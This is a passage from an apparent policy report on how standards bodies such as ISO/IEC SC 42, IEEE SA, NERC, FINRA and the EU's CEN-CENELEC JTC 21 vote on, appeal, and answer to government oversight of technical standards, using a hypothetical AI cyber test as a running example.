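ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI inside an organisation, illustrates the early stages. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020. In October 2020 it approved a project plan and gave the work to one of its working groups. The standard was still on the committee's list of projects two years later, and ISO and IEC published it in 2023.

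### How a draft can win two-thirds of the votes and still fail

Once the chair finds consensus, the central office sends the draft to every national body for a 12-week vote, known as the enquiry. Countries outside SC 42 can vote too. The draft passes only if it meets two conditions:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against.

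Abstentions don't count towards either. In the example below, the cyber test meets the two-thirds condition and still fails.

| | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 17 | 7 | 70.8 per cent in favour, which is enough |
| Other countries | 2 | 1 | No separate condition |
| All countries | 19 | 8 | 29.6 per cent against, which is too many |

The draft has more than twice as many supporters as opponents, but eight of the 27 countries have blocked it. If one opponent abstained, 26.9 per cent of the votes would still be against. If two did, the figure would fall to 24 per cent and the draft would pass.

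When no outside country votes, the one-quarter condition is harder to meet because it requires support from three-quarters of the participating members. The two-thirds condition matters only when outside countries support a draft that divides the committee. If participating members voted 16 to eight in favour of a draft, it would need at least eight favourable votes from other countries, and no negative ones, to pass.

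ISO points out that the one-quarter condition counts votes from countries that took no part in developing the standard. This helps protect countries that would be subject to a test written mostly by countries with large AI industries. But a company that wants to block the test can also seek allies in countries where few people have studied it.

A country cannot vote in favour on condition that the committee changes the draft. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments. If the committee's leaders think a country's reasons are not clearly technical and the country disagrees, the dispute goes to the technical management board.

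Two of the eight opponents might have rejected the cyber test because small companies could not afford to run it. If the board ruled that cost was not a technical reason, only six of 25 votes would count against the draft, and it would pass with its text unchanged.

After the vote, the secretariat has 12 weeks to prepare a report with every comment and its own observations on each. The central office circulates this report to all national bodies. The process resembles Meta's point-by-point replies to its Oversight Board, except that the secretariat cannot overrule a failed ballot. If the draft failed, the chair can circulate a revised version for another vote, return it to the committee for comments, or try to publish it as a Technical Specification. Cancelling the project requires a committee decision. If two participating members object to the chair's choice within eight weeks, the committee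 must discuss the draft at a meeting.

A draft that passes without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. If it needs changes, the committee either holds a second enquiry vote or puts the revised text to a final six-week vote with the same two conditions. Nobody may make technical changes during the final vote, and the central office archives any comments for the standard's next review. A laboratory that found a flaw in the cyber test during the final vote would have to persuade countries to vote against the whole standard or wait for the review.

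### Appeals that can reach the content

Companies, charities and individual experts cannot appeal against SC 42's decisions themselves. They have to persuade a national body that participates in the committee to appeal for them within eight weeks. The appeal goes first to JTC 1, then to the technical management board and finally to the council board, which has 12 weeks to decide.

The grounds for appeal are wider than in many appeal systems. A country can challenge an action or a failure to act by SC 42, arguing either that it broke the rules or that it was not in the best interests of trade or of "such public factors as safety, health or environment". If SC 42 approved a cyber test so easy to pass that it endangered hospitals, a country could appeal over that danger even if SC 42 had followed the rules.

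Under the ISO/IEC rules, however, an appeal about a draft must also involve a question of principle, or the draft's contents must be capable of damaging ISO's or IEC's reputation. A country would probably not qualify merely because it preferred a threshold of 30 per cent to one of 60, but it would have a better chance if it could show that models passing the test had already broken into real hospitals' computer systems.

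The bodies that hear appeals are also not very independent. JTC 1 is made up of national bodies, some of which will have voted for the draft in SC 42. At the next level, the central office must refer the appeal to the technical management board within four weeks, and the board must treat both sides equally and invite them to argue their case by video. Work on the draft continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote, so opponents cannot use an appeal to run out the project's 36 months.

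### IEEE's route from working group to Standards Board

At IEEE, individuals or organisations take part instead of countries. IEEE SA's *Policies and Procedures for Standards Development for the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* (2020) set out how its AI committee works, and the rules of IEEE SA, the association's standards arm, cover the later stages. A cyber test would go through these steps:

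1. The AI committee approves a project request by majority vote. A committee of the Standards Board checks that the project falls within IEEE's scope and that interested parties have suitable representation. The Standards Board then approves or refuses the project.
2. A working group writes the test. It is responsible for the "definitive content" and for answering objections.
3. The AI committee decides whether to send the draft to a ballot, but may review only whether the working group followed the procedure.
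4. A balloting group votes on the draft. Its members belong to IEEE SA or pay a fee for that ballot, and no single interest may dominate it.
5. A review committee of 12 to 15 people recommends that the Standards Board approve or disapprove the standard.
6. The Standards Board votes.

The Standards Board has 18 to 26 voting members, according to IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*. The Board of Governors, which controls policy and finance, appoints nearly all of them for one-year terms, and most can serve no more than three consecutive terms. A standard needs the votes of at least 75 per cent of the members present. With 24 present, that is 18 votes, so seven members could stop the cyber test by voting against it or abstaining.

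The bylaws restrict what the Standards Board votes on, so members may not use seven votes to block a standard because they think a test in it is too strict. By approving a standard, the Board certifies that the experts met IEEE's procedural requirements, that the ballot shows consensus, and that they considered unresolved objections along with the reasons for not resolving them. The review committee applies the same criteria, under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*. The bylaws also require all technical decisions to be made at or below the level of the committee responsible for the standard.

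The Standards Board therefore judges only procedure. It can refuse a standard if the working group ignored an objection, for instance, but it cannot raise the threshold from 30 per cent to 60. After a refusal, only the working group and its parent committee can change the text. The trustees of the IFRS Foundation are similarly kept out of technical decisions, but unlike the board, they never vote on a standard.

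A review of procedure can still become a judgment about content. IEEE SA defines consensus as "much more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity", and leaves the Standards Board to judge whether the affected interests have reached it. A board member who disliked the cyber test could claim that the working group had not tried hard enough to satisfy the companies that opposed it. Since no formula defines enough effort, six like-minded colleagues could then block the test on what looked like a procedural ground. The board could also have refused to approve the project at the outset.

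Appeals at IEEE are narrower than at ISO and IEC. Someone with a complaint about the AI committee's procedure must raise it with the working group, then with the committee, and then file a written appeal within 30 days of the event. At least five uninvolved committee members decide, within 45 days of receiving the appeal, whether to recommend a three-person panel. They can decline if the complaint concerns a technical or ethical issue, or if the person did not try to settle it informally. A person who loses can appeal to the Standards Board, which won't reconsider technical decisions or hear claims based only on ethics. IEEE has separate committees for ethical complaints.

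Anyone directly and materially affected can appeal at IEEE without the support of a government or national body. A small security firm, for example, could complain that the working group never answered its comments, which it could not do by itself at ISO. A rule change described by IEEE SA (2019) also requires that voters with unresolved objections receive written notice that the board has approved the standard and that they have a right to appeal.

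### ANSI's requirements and the rule against dominance

ANSI represents the United States at ISO and accredits American standards developers, including IEEE SA. It does not usually write the standards itself. Accredited developers must keep their work open to affected parties, seek a balance of interests, prevent any one interest from dominating, answer objections in writing and provide an appeals process.

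Openness is the easiest to check. Anyone with a material interest can attend IEEE's standards development meetings. Participants must disclose their affiliations, including anyone who pays for their participation directly or indirectly. A consultant on the cyber test would therefore have to name the AI company funding her participation, and she could lose some or all of her rights to take part if she refused. Consultants on Europe's AI committee do not have to publicly name the companies funding them.

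The rule against dominance can change the result of a ballot. Suppose 40 people vote on a very lax version of the cyber test. Sixteen work for the same AI developer and vote in favour, and the other 24 split evenly, so the draft gets 28 of 40 votes, or 70 per cent. If the Standards Board finds that the developer dominated the ballot, the normal remedy is to combine its employees' votes into one. The draft then has 13 of 25 votes, or 52 per cent, which falls short of IEEE's definition of consensus because it is not much more than a simple majority.

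The committee responsible for the standard watches for dominance and can recommend a remedy, but only the Standards Board can order one. This is probably the Board's most important power over the outcome, and the Board can use it without taking a position on how to test an AI model.

Dominance is harder to prove when the votes come from several companies. If four developers each sent four employees to the ballot, no company would stand out, although all 16 employees might want the same lax test. IEEE's definition covers dominance by an interest category, such as all AI developers, so the board could act. But it would have to decide that the companies voted alike because they shared an interest, rather than because they agreed about the evidence.

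Balance rules also depend on how the interest categories are defined. If "developers", "cloud providers" and "consultants" counted as three interests, companies with similar aims could fill most of the seats without breaking any rule. IEEE's AI committee can change its own interest categories by a two-thirds vote, but it must notify the Standards Board.

IEEE participants must consider every objection and make a concerted effort to resolve it, but they don't have to persuade the objector. For example, a working group could tell a hospital's security team that it had considered their evidence and still preferred a threshold of 60 per cent. If the group gave its reasons, it would probably have met this duty.

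### What a review of procedure lets through

Limiting a board to procedure protects experts from directors who answer to sponsors or politicians. An AI company that lost the argument in the working group could not ask friends on the Standards Board to weaken the test. The experts also have more reason to spend years on a draft if nobody can rewrite it at the end, as Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory of committees predicts. Directors without a background in security don't have to judge a method for testing models.

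A bad standard can satisfy every procedural requirement. If everyone who joined the working group wanted a threshold of 90 per cent, and the ballot went smoothly, the Standards Board would have no procedural reason to reject it. People who might suffer from a cyberattack would be unlikely to have joined, because most would never have heard of the project. Open meetings do little to help people who don't know about them or can't follow the discussion.

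A similar problem would arise if a laboratory found after the ballot that some models had been trained on the simulated networks. Unless someone had raised this in a comment in time, the board would have no clear ground for refusing the test. The ballot would still show a consensus, even though the voters did not know the test was broken.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the process was fair. The ISO/IEC rules bar participants from commenting publicly on positions that others took in meetings, and require officers to destroy any recordings once the minutes are approved. Minutes of IEEE's AI committee must not attribute comments to individuals, but they list attendees and their employers. These rules help engineers speak freely and disagree with their employers, but make it hard to find out whether a threshold rose after one company complained.

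Letting the board rewrite technical text would bring back the danger of a captured board. A narrower remedy would let the board send a standard back on safety grounds, with written reasons and a short deadline, but not change it. ISO and IEC already allow appeals concerning public safety. An AI body could do the same, let affected people file these appeals, as IEEE does with procedural ones, and have engineers from outside the working group judge the evidence.

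### How long it takes

ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced that a single rulebook for ISO and IEC would take effect on 5 October 2026, replacing the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1. By default, members have 12 weeks to vote on a proposal, eight to comment on a committee draft, 12 for the enquiry vote and six for the final vote. These periods total 38 weeks, excluding time to write or revise the text. ISO's older explanation of the process gave members two months for the final vote, so the new period is only two or three weeks shorter.

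The chair can shorten the vote on a proposal to eight weeks and skip the committee draft. A draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes needs no final vote. With all of these shortcuts, voting would take 20 weeks. But skipping stages suits a test that nearly everyone accepts, and a cyber test that could delay a product launch is unlikely to be accepted that widely.

A contested draft can take much longer without anyone missing a deadline. After the enquiry vote closes, the secretariat has up to 16 weeks to prepare the final text, the central office has 12 weeks to distribute it, and members have six weeks to vote, a total of 34 weeks. The central office also cancels any project with a 36-month limit that has not reached the enquiry stage by month 30. Opponents can therefore stop a test by keeping it from that stage for 30 months, unless the committee gets its one extension.

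With the extension, an ISO/IEC project can take up to four years to reach the final vote. An IEEE project also has four years, and the committee can ask for more time. Projects can finish sooner, but ISO/IEC 42001 took about three years from project plan to publication, and the advisory group had started a year earlier. Work on a cyber test published this month after four years of development would have begun before ChatGPT was released.

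The volume of comments probably adds to the delay, because committees have to respond to all of them. In autumn 2022, SC 42 set up a group to decide how to handle comments on its drafts, and adopted the group's recommendations in April 2023. Revision is also slow. IEEE requires it only every ten years, although its bylaws encourage committees to review a standard whenever new information appears. For a test of frontier models, a review every six or twelve months would be more sensible.

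### Who can afford to take part

A country that participates in SC 42 must pay for its national standards body, its experts' travel and usually several days of their time at each meeting. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the cost of a standard includes all of these expenses and the offices in Geneva, which national bodies fund mainly through their dues. The rules encourage remote attendance, and SC 42 met online during the pandemic. Remote attendance saves airfare, but a security engineer's salary must still be paid and is likely to be the larger expense.

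Countries that can't keep up lose influence. A participating member that fails to vote on a draft and does not respond satisfactorily to a reminder within four weeks becomes an observer and must wait a year to regain its place. The same can happen if it misses two meetings in a row and has no experts on the work. An observer can still vote in the enquiry and final ballots, but by then the working group has chosen the attacks, the networks and the threshold, and the observer can only accept or reject them as a whole.

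SC 42's list of officers from November 2024 names 13 convenors, who lead working groups and joint working groups. Eleven came from rich countries, including two each from Britain and Japan, and the other two came from China and South Africa. Leading a group takes more time than joining one, so the list probably understates how many poorer countries take part. It doesn't show how many of the convenors worked for AI companies.

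IEEE is cheaper for an individual. Ordinary members of a working group for individuals pay no membership fee, and people who can't afford a meeting fee can ask the AI committee's chair to waive it. Voting in the ballot requires IEEE SA membership or a fee. In a working group whose members are organisations, each organisation must join IEEE SA before it can vote in the group, and non-members can speak only if the chair allows it.

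Time is the bigger obstacle here too. To vote on the AI committee, a person must attend two of its last four meetings, for at least half of each. An AI company can assign an engineer to attend as part of her job. A nurse, a hospital administrator or someone at a small charity would have to attend on top of their regular work, and would lose the vote after missing too many meetings unless the chair made an exception. The same rules apply to everyone, but the company's engineer is much more likely to still be there when the group settles the threshold.

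## Government power over private standards bodies in the United States

IEEE and ISO can publish standards without a government's permission. American brokers and electricity companies also follow rules written by private bodies, but a federal agency has backstop authority over each of those bodies, which can include the power to approve, refuse, order or replace its rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the electricity grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules itself, but FERC has to send a standard it rejects back to NERC.

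### FINRA and the SEC

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. Almost every brokerage that deals with the public must join, so a firm can't escape a rule by resigning. Members' fees fund FINRA's work, and its board has the public majority mentioned earlier.

The SEC's powers come from section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. FINRA must file every proposed rule with a statement of its purpose, and the SEC publishes it for comment. The SEC then has 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to approve the rule, disapprove it or start formal proceedings. Proceedings must end within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses a deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.

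Some changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days and open proceedings. FINRA can therefore raise money without waiting for Congress or the SEC, which gives it some protection from a government that wants to cut off its funding.

The SEC must approve a rule FINRA proposes if it is consistent with the securities laws, so it can't refuse one just because it would have written something different. But it can then use a separate power to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules. To do so, it has to publish the new text with its reasons, hear objections in person and in writing, and explain how it settled any disputed facts it relied on. The new text becomes part of FINRA's rulebook.

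Suppose an AI standards body worked under an agency with the SEC's powers, and the body's board raised the threshold in its cyber test from 30 to 60 per cent. The agency could restore the 30 per cent threshold. The agency could also add a cyber test if the body had never written one.

The SEC can also punish FINRA and its directors. It can remove a director who wilfully broke the rules, abused their authority or, without a reasonable excuse, failed to enforce the rules. It can also suspend FINRA's registration for up to a year or revoke it. Removing a director is a more believable threat than revocation, which is probably too drastic to use over one bad rule because somebody else would immediately have to oversee the brokers.

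### NERC's ballot and FERC's remand

Congress made grid standards compulsory in 2005. A law article, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), calls the arrangement a novel combination of industry self-regulation and technical expertise with significant federal oversight. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act (*Title 16—Conservation § 824o*) allows FERC to certify only one organisation to write the standards. The organisation must be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, but must give them fair representation in choosing its directors. NERC, the certified organisation, is not a government agency, but FERC controls its money more closely than the SEC controls FINRA's. In October 2024, for example, FERC (2024) approved NERC's business plan and budget for 2025.

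A team of specialists drafts each standard, and the industry then votes in ten groups called segments, such as generating companies, transmission owners and large electricity users. NERC calculates the share in favour within each segment and averages the results, so a segment with 60 voters counts no more than one with ten. (A segment with fewer than ten voters counts for proportionally less.) A standard normally needs two-thirds of this weighted vote. In this invented example, only three segments take part:

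| Segment | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating companies | 12 | 48 | 20 per cent |
| Transmission owners | 16 | 4 | 80 per cent |
| Large electricity users | 8 | 2 | 80 per cent |

Of the 90 voters, 36 (40 per cent) support the draft, but weighting the votes raises its support to 60 per cent. The draft still fails because it needs two-thirds. The weighting stops generating companies from winning by sheer numbers when they would bear most of the cost.

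If a draft passes, NERC's board of trustees decides whether to adopt it. If the board does, NERC files the standard with FERC. FERC may approve a standard that is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how the standard would affect competition. If FERC disapproves of any part, it must send the standard back to NERC. It can also order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter".

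The law does not settle how specific such an order can be. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* (2023) identifies this as a source of conflict, because an order that prescribes every detail would amount to writing the standard. FERC can also propose changes to NERC's internal rules and put them into effect after public comment, if it finds that they meet the legal tests. An agency may therefore be able to change how a private body votes on standards even if it can't write them itself.

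### The standard that failed three ballots

Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind farms connect to the grid through electronic inverters. When voltage or frequency jumps after a fault, some of these plants cut their output or disconnect, which makes the disturbance worse. In October 2023, FERC ordered NERC to write standards that would keep these plants running through such disturbances, with the first group due by 4 November 2024.

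FERC's order came close to drafting the standard itself. According to NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered, Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-029-1* (2024), the standard had to require plants to keep feeding current into the grid during a disturbance and let them disconnect only to protect their equipment. FERC let NERC consider exemptions from the voltage requirements, but only for existing plants that could not comply without physical changes. It left the numerical limits to NERC and declined to require NERC to use an existing voluntary standard from IEEE.

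The industry voted the draft down three times. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024) records comments from about 112 companies on the third version. The ballot on that version closed on 12 August 2024, less than three months before the deadline. Three days later the trustees invoked Rule 321, which gives them special powers when voters have rejected a standard written in response to a government order. They told NERC's staff and its Standards Committee, which manages the drafting process, to hold a technical conference, revise the draft and put it to another ballot by 30 September. This time, the trustees could consider adopting the draft if it won at least 60 per cent of the weighted vote.

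The conference on 4 and 5 September produced evidence that FERC could hardly have found by itself. Many plants designed before 2014 could not meet the draft's frequency limits, which were wider than IEEE's. One panellist estimated that about 20 gigawatts of installed capacity would fail to meet them. Others pointed out that the recent incidents NERC had presented all involved voltage, so the case for such demanding frequency limits looked weak.

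NERC also polled the people attending. Afterwards its staff met representatives of the Standards Committee, some of the drafters and FERC's own staff to settle the text:

| Question | Most popular answer | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| How to define "ride-through" | Ability to withstand disturbances "inside defined limits" (68 per cent) | An edited version of the runner-up, which got 16 per cent |
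| Limits for existing plants | Keep NERC's older limits (64 per cent) | IEEE's limits, with exemptions for hardware that can't meet them |
| Limits for future plants | IEEE's limits (90 per cent) | IEEE's limits |

NERC gave its reasons in a memorandum to the trustees and the industry. The popular definition relied on phrases such as "as specified", which would be hard to apply across several standards. The older limits would have required less of existing plants than most were built to do. This is a fairly good rationale because it describes the rejected options and explains why they were rejected, and anyone can check it against the conference transcript.

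The revised draft passed, and NERC filed it on the day it was due. FERC approved it in July 2025 in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025). FERC gave NERC 12 months to clarify what evidence an owner needs for an exemption, and to decide whether special treatment was warranted for some plants that connect through high-voltage direct current lines and might overheat, and for some that were still under construction. FERC thought the owners' concerns were plausible but found that nobody had raised them earlier, so it referred them to NERC's experts. By approving the standard while ordering more work, FERC avoided the main drawback of a remand, which is that the old rule stays in force while the experts revise the new one.

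The industry could no longer block this standard, but it still influenced it. The failed ballots led to the removal of the frequency limits that went beyond IEEE's, and existing plants got exemptions from frequency as well as voltage requirements. The evidence about older hardware suggests that some of these changes were justified, but some of the people best placed to say that strict limits were impractical were the owners who would have had to pay for them.

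FERC's staff joined discussions of the text that FERC later had to judge. That probably made a remand less likely, but it blurs the rule that the agency doesn't write standards. An AI body that copied this arrangement could require the agency to publish what its staff said in such meetings.

Rule 321 helps only when an agency has ordered a standard. Without an order, a failed ballot can leave the old rule in place for as long as the industry wants. Failed ballots are not rare. A standard on preparing power plants for cold weather got 42.29 per cent in late 2024 (NERC, 2024). FERC still orders standards. The Troutman Energy Report, for example, describes an order of 16 July 2026 that required NERC to file rules on the risks of connecting computational loads, such as data centres, to the grid.

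### How much government power a private body can hold

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can let a private body govern other people. Lawyers call this limit the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed large coal producers and miners' representatives to set working hours for the whole industry, including competitors who had not agreed. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed coal prices and a government commission approved, rejected or changed them. Courts have read these cases to mean that a private body may help to regulate if it remains subordinate to a public agency.

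*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested whether FINRA was subordinate enough to the SEC. FINRA had begun an expedited proceeding to expel Alpine, a Utah brokerage, from membership, which would have shut it out of most of its business. Alpine could ask the SEC to review an expulsion. But under section 19, a request for review does not suspend a penalty unless the SEC orders it, so the firm could have collapsed before any public official reviewed the case.

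In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine would probably succeed on this point. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not hold that FINRA itself was unconstitutional or stop it from writing rules. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

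The statute gives electricity companies slightly more protection. A NERC penalty can't take effect until the 31st day after NERC files notice with FERC, so FERC has a month to step in. But as with FINRA, asking for a review does not automatically suspend the penalty after that.

The clearest dispute over private rule-writing comes from horse racing. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down a law that let a private authority write national racing rules, because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the rules only on narrow grounds and could not change them. Within weeks, Congress amended the law to let the commission "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, wording close to that of the SEC's power. Appeals courts then accepted the authority's rule-writing but disagreed about its power to enforce them.

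The Supreme Court sent the racing cases back for reconsideration in June 2025, after deciding *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case it upheld, by six votes to three, a subsidy scheme for telephone and internet services. A private company estimates how much money the scheme needs, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. The ruling suggests that courts will tolerate a large private role as long as the agency itself makes the decisions.

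On this reasoning, the power to amend rules is a constitutional safeguard as well as a practical one. FERC cannot edit NERC's standards, which might make NERC more exposed to constitutional challenge than FINRA, but FERC's other powers probably keep NERC subordinate. No grid standard binds anyone until FERC approves it, and FERC judges whether it serves the public interest as well as whether it fits the statute. FERC can also demand a different standard and enforce standards itself. An AI body with power to fine developers or stop a release would be legally safest if its penalties took effect only after an agency reviewed them, at least where a delay in enforcement would not endanger anyone.

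### Amendment and remand compared

| | SEC and FINRA | FERC and NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agency write the rule? | Yes, after public comment | No, but it can order one on a specific matter |
| Deadline for judging a proposal | 45 to 240 days | None in the statute |
| If the agency does nothing | The rule takes effect | The old rule stays |

The SEC's model is faster than FERC's when the private body wants the rule, because the SEC has deadlines. FERC took almost nine months to approve the inverter standard, longer than the SEC's maximum, and the whole process took 21 months from FERC's order. FERC said in that order that the industry had known about the problem since at least 2016. A cyber test started in October 2023 on the same timetable would have reached developers in August 2025, after the models it was written for had become outdated.

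The SEC can take a long time to amend a rule, because it must publish a text, hold a hearing and answer objections, and the statute sets no deadline for finishing. But the SEC controls the work, whereas FERC has to wait for drafters, voters and trustees who may not want to hurry.

The default outcome when an agency does not act matters just as much for safety. An understaffed agency with the SEC's deadlines could let a weak test through by accident, while an agency with FERC's powers could leave a strong test waiting for years. For AI, the law could treat an agency's silence as approval if the new test is stricter and as refusal if it is laxer. Somebody would still have to decide whether the new test is stricter or laxer, which is hard when it changes several parts of the old one at once.

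NERC's model makes better use of expertise because FERC can explain what a standard must achieve and let engineers work out how, as it did with the inverters. An agency that rewrites thresholds itself has the same problems as a board that amends drafts. It depends on the industry for information unless it has its own specialists, and it gives the experts less reason to do difficult research.

Political pressure is harder to compare, because the agencies have become less independent. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. If so, a president who wanted a laxer cyber test could press an SEC-style agency to write one. The agency would have to give reasons and defend them in court,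 but it would not need the experts' consent.

A president who could act only through a FERC-style agency would find it harder to weaken an existing test. The agency could order a new version, but experts would have to draft it, and the industry and the trustees would have to accept it. This protection is weaker if AI companies dominate the ballot, since they may want the laxer test too. The president could still stop new tests fairly easily, by having the agency reject them or cut the standards body's budget.

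Whether the agency should be able to amend standards or only remand them therefore depends mostly on who controls the private body. If company employees run it, the agency needs the power to amend, because otherwise it can only send a standard back to the same people. If the board is independent and the experts are trustworthy, remand is enough for most purposes and gives a hostile administration less power over the standards. In both cases, the agency should be able to order a test on a subject the body has avoided.

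### What FINRA would be without the SEC

Some of the 2026 plans for AI borrow FINRA's name or structure without putting a government agency above the new body. FINRA's industry funding, professional staff and public board majority are the easiest parts to copy, but they are not the source of its authority over brokers.

Federal law requires brokers to join FINRA, so FINRA can fine a large firm without worrying that it will leave. A brokerage that FINRA expels loses most of its business, which is why Alpine went to court. A voluntary AI body would have to worry about members leaving, and a developer it expelled could keep selling its models.

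Without an agency, nobody outside the body could overturn a lax rule or add one that its members had blocked. The U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations* also bars the SEC from registering an association until the SEC determines that the association can enforce compliance. A voluntary AI body could open with no inspectors. Its board could promise to remove directors who protected their former employers, but the other directors would have to carry that out.

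Small developers would also lose the chance to appeal to a public official if they believed larger rivals had written a test to keep them out of the market. Competitors who agree to delay products may break antitrust law, and their defence is weaker when no agency has supervised the agreement.

A purely voluntary body avoids the problem in *Alpine* because it has no government power for a court to take away, but its decisions are not binding on their own. Contracts could partly fix this by having developers agree in advance to pay a penalty or accept an arbitrator's decision. Each developer would have to sign, however, and would presumably check first how it could withdraw.

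Gadinis thinks independent standards and auditors would serve AI better than a regulator under presidential control, and he cites accounting as the precedent. But public agencies play a larger part in his own history of accounting than that suggests. The international accounting body was, in his words, "a club" for a quarter of a century, until the SEC said it would not recognise the body's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the body separated its standard-setters from the industry that funded them. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no power over the text of the standards.

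A government could put the same kind of pressure on an AI body without creating a new regulator. For instance, it might refuse to buy models that had passed only the body's tests until the body had an independent board and published its reasons. This would work best on developers that sell a lot to the government and have little effect on those that don't need the contracts.

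## How the European Union accepts or refuses standards and codes for AI

The European Union also relies on private bodies to write technical rules for AI, but those rules are voluntary for companies. The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and leaves the technical detail to standards from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, independent experts drafted a Code of Practice. The European Commission strongly influences whether following the standards or the code helps a company show that it has obeyed the law.

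### What following a harmonised standard is worth

A harmonised standard is one that a recognised European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, companies that follow it gain the presumption of compliance. A company can use another method, but it must itself show that the method satisfies the Act.

This presumption gives companies a strong reason to follow a voluntary standard, so the people who write the standard influence more than engineering. Suppose a standard on bias let a hiring system reject qualified women up to five percentage points more often than equally qualified men. Most companies would probably aim for five points, although no legislator had voted for it. When the European Ombudsman opened her inquiry into the AI standards, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad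 discretionary choices of this kind as well as technical ones.

### The Commission's controls over a standard

The Commission first exercises control through its request for standards. It asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and replaced that request with an amended one in 2025. The two organisations must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small firms and civil society.

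The European Commission also watches the drafting. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it listed seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, the joint committee that writes the standards. They cannot vote and do not draft, but they can warn the experts about text the Commission would later refuse. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

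These reviews can change a draft considerably. In late 2025 the Commission listed improvements that the cybersecurity draft needed before it could qualify for citation, and the drafters began rewriting the whole document. The drafters still formally controlled the text, but they had good reason to do as the Commission asked, because a standard it won't cite is worth much less to the companies that would use it.

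Once CEN and CENELEC deliver a finished standard, the Commission assesses it against a checklist agreed with them. Under the checklist, for example, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should give reproducible results. The Commission plans to use its own staff for this instead of the outside consultants who often do such work.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that fails the assessment, but says it has no power to interfere in the technical content. A refused standard can still exist as an ordinary voluntary document. For example, the Commission had judged the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act, but in November 2025 JTC 21 put the international text to a vote for direct adoption in Europe. A separate standard covered the Act's requirements.

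National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard that they think does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. When Euronews (2025) reported on corporate influence over AI standards, the Commission pointed to these objections as a safeguard. The safeguard is fairly weak, because the Commission rules on objections to standards it has itself cited.

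The Commission's strongest power is to write its own common specifications, which give companies the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards do. Article 41 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows this if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request for standards, miss its deadline or deliver inadequate standards, provided that representatives of the member states support the text. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to write any common specifications. It said it could issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

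The Commission therefore cannot edit a private text, which gives it less power than the SEC has over FINRA's rules. In one respect it has more power than FERC, because it can replace a text it dislikes. How much CEN and CENELEC fear this depends on whether they think the Commission could write a replacement. A dozen officials were enough to review the drafts, but writing a full set of specifications would take far more people.

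### How JTC 21 fell behind

The 2023 request asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, but JTC 21 missed that date. Slides in a Council of the EU document projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, although the rules for high-risk systems were then due to apply from August 2026. Companies could therefore have had to obey the law before they had an accepted way to show that they did.

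The slides listed the causes as the complexity of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations could be right, because a committee with hundreds of members may still have few who understand both AI and standards. Each new member can also comment on every draft. By December 2025 the group writing the risk management standard was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its text.

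CEN and CENELEC each have a technical board that oversees the standards programme. On 30 September 2025 the boards stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the trade union confederation ETUC helps to produce. The pause would last until the working groups had dealt with public comments on the requested standards. This seems reasonable, since it affected what the experts worked on but not how they wrote standards.

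### The boards' intervention in October 2025

The boards went much further two weeks later. Normally a working group agrees a draft, which then goes to a Public Enquiry, where national standards bodies vote and anyone in a member country can comment. The group revises the text in response, and the national bodies approve it in a Formal Vote. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the boards changed both the beginning and the end of this process:

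- They asked JTC 21 to have a small drafting group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments".
- They allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the result of the Public Enquiry was positive.

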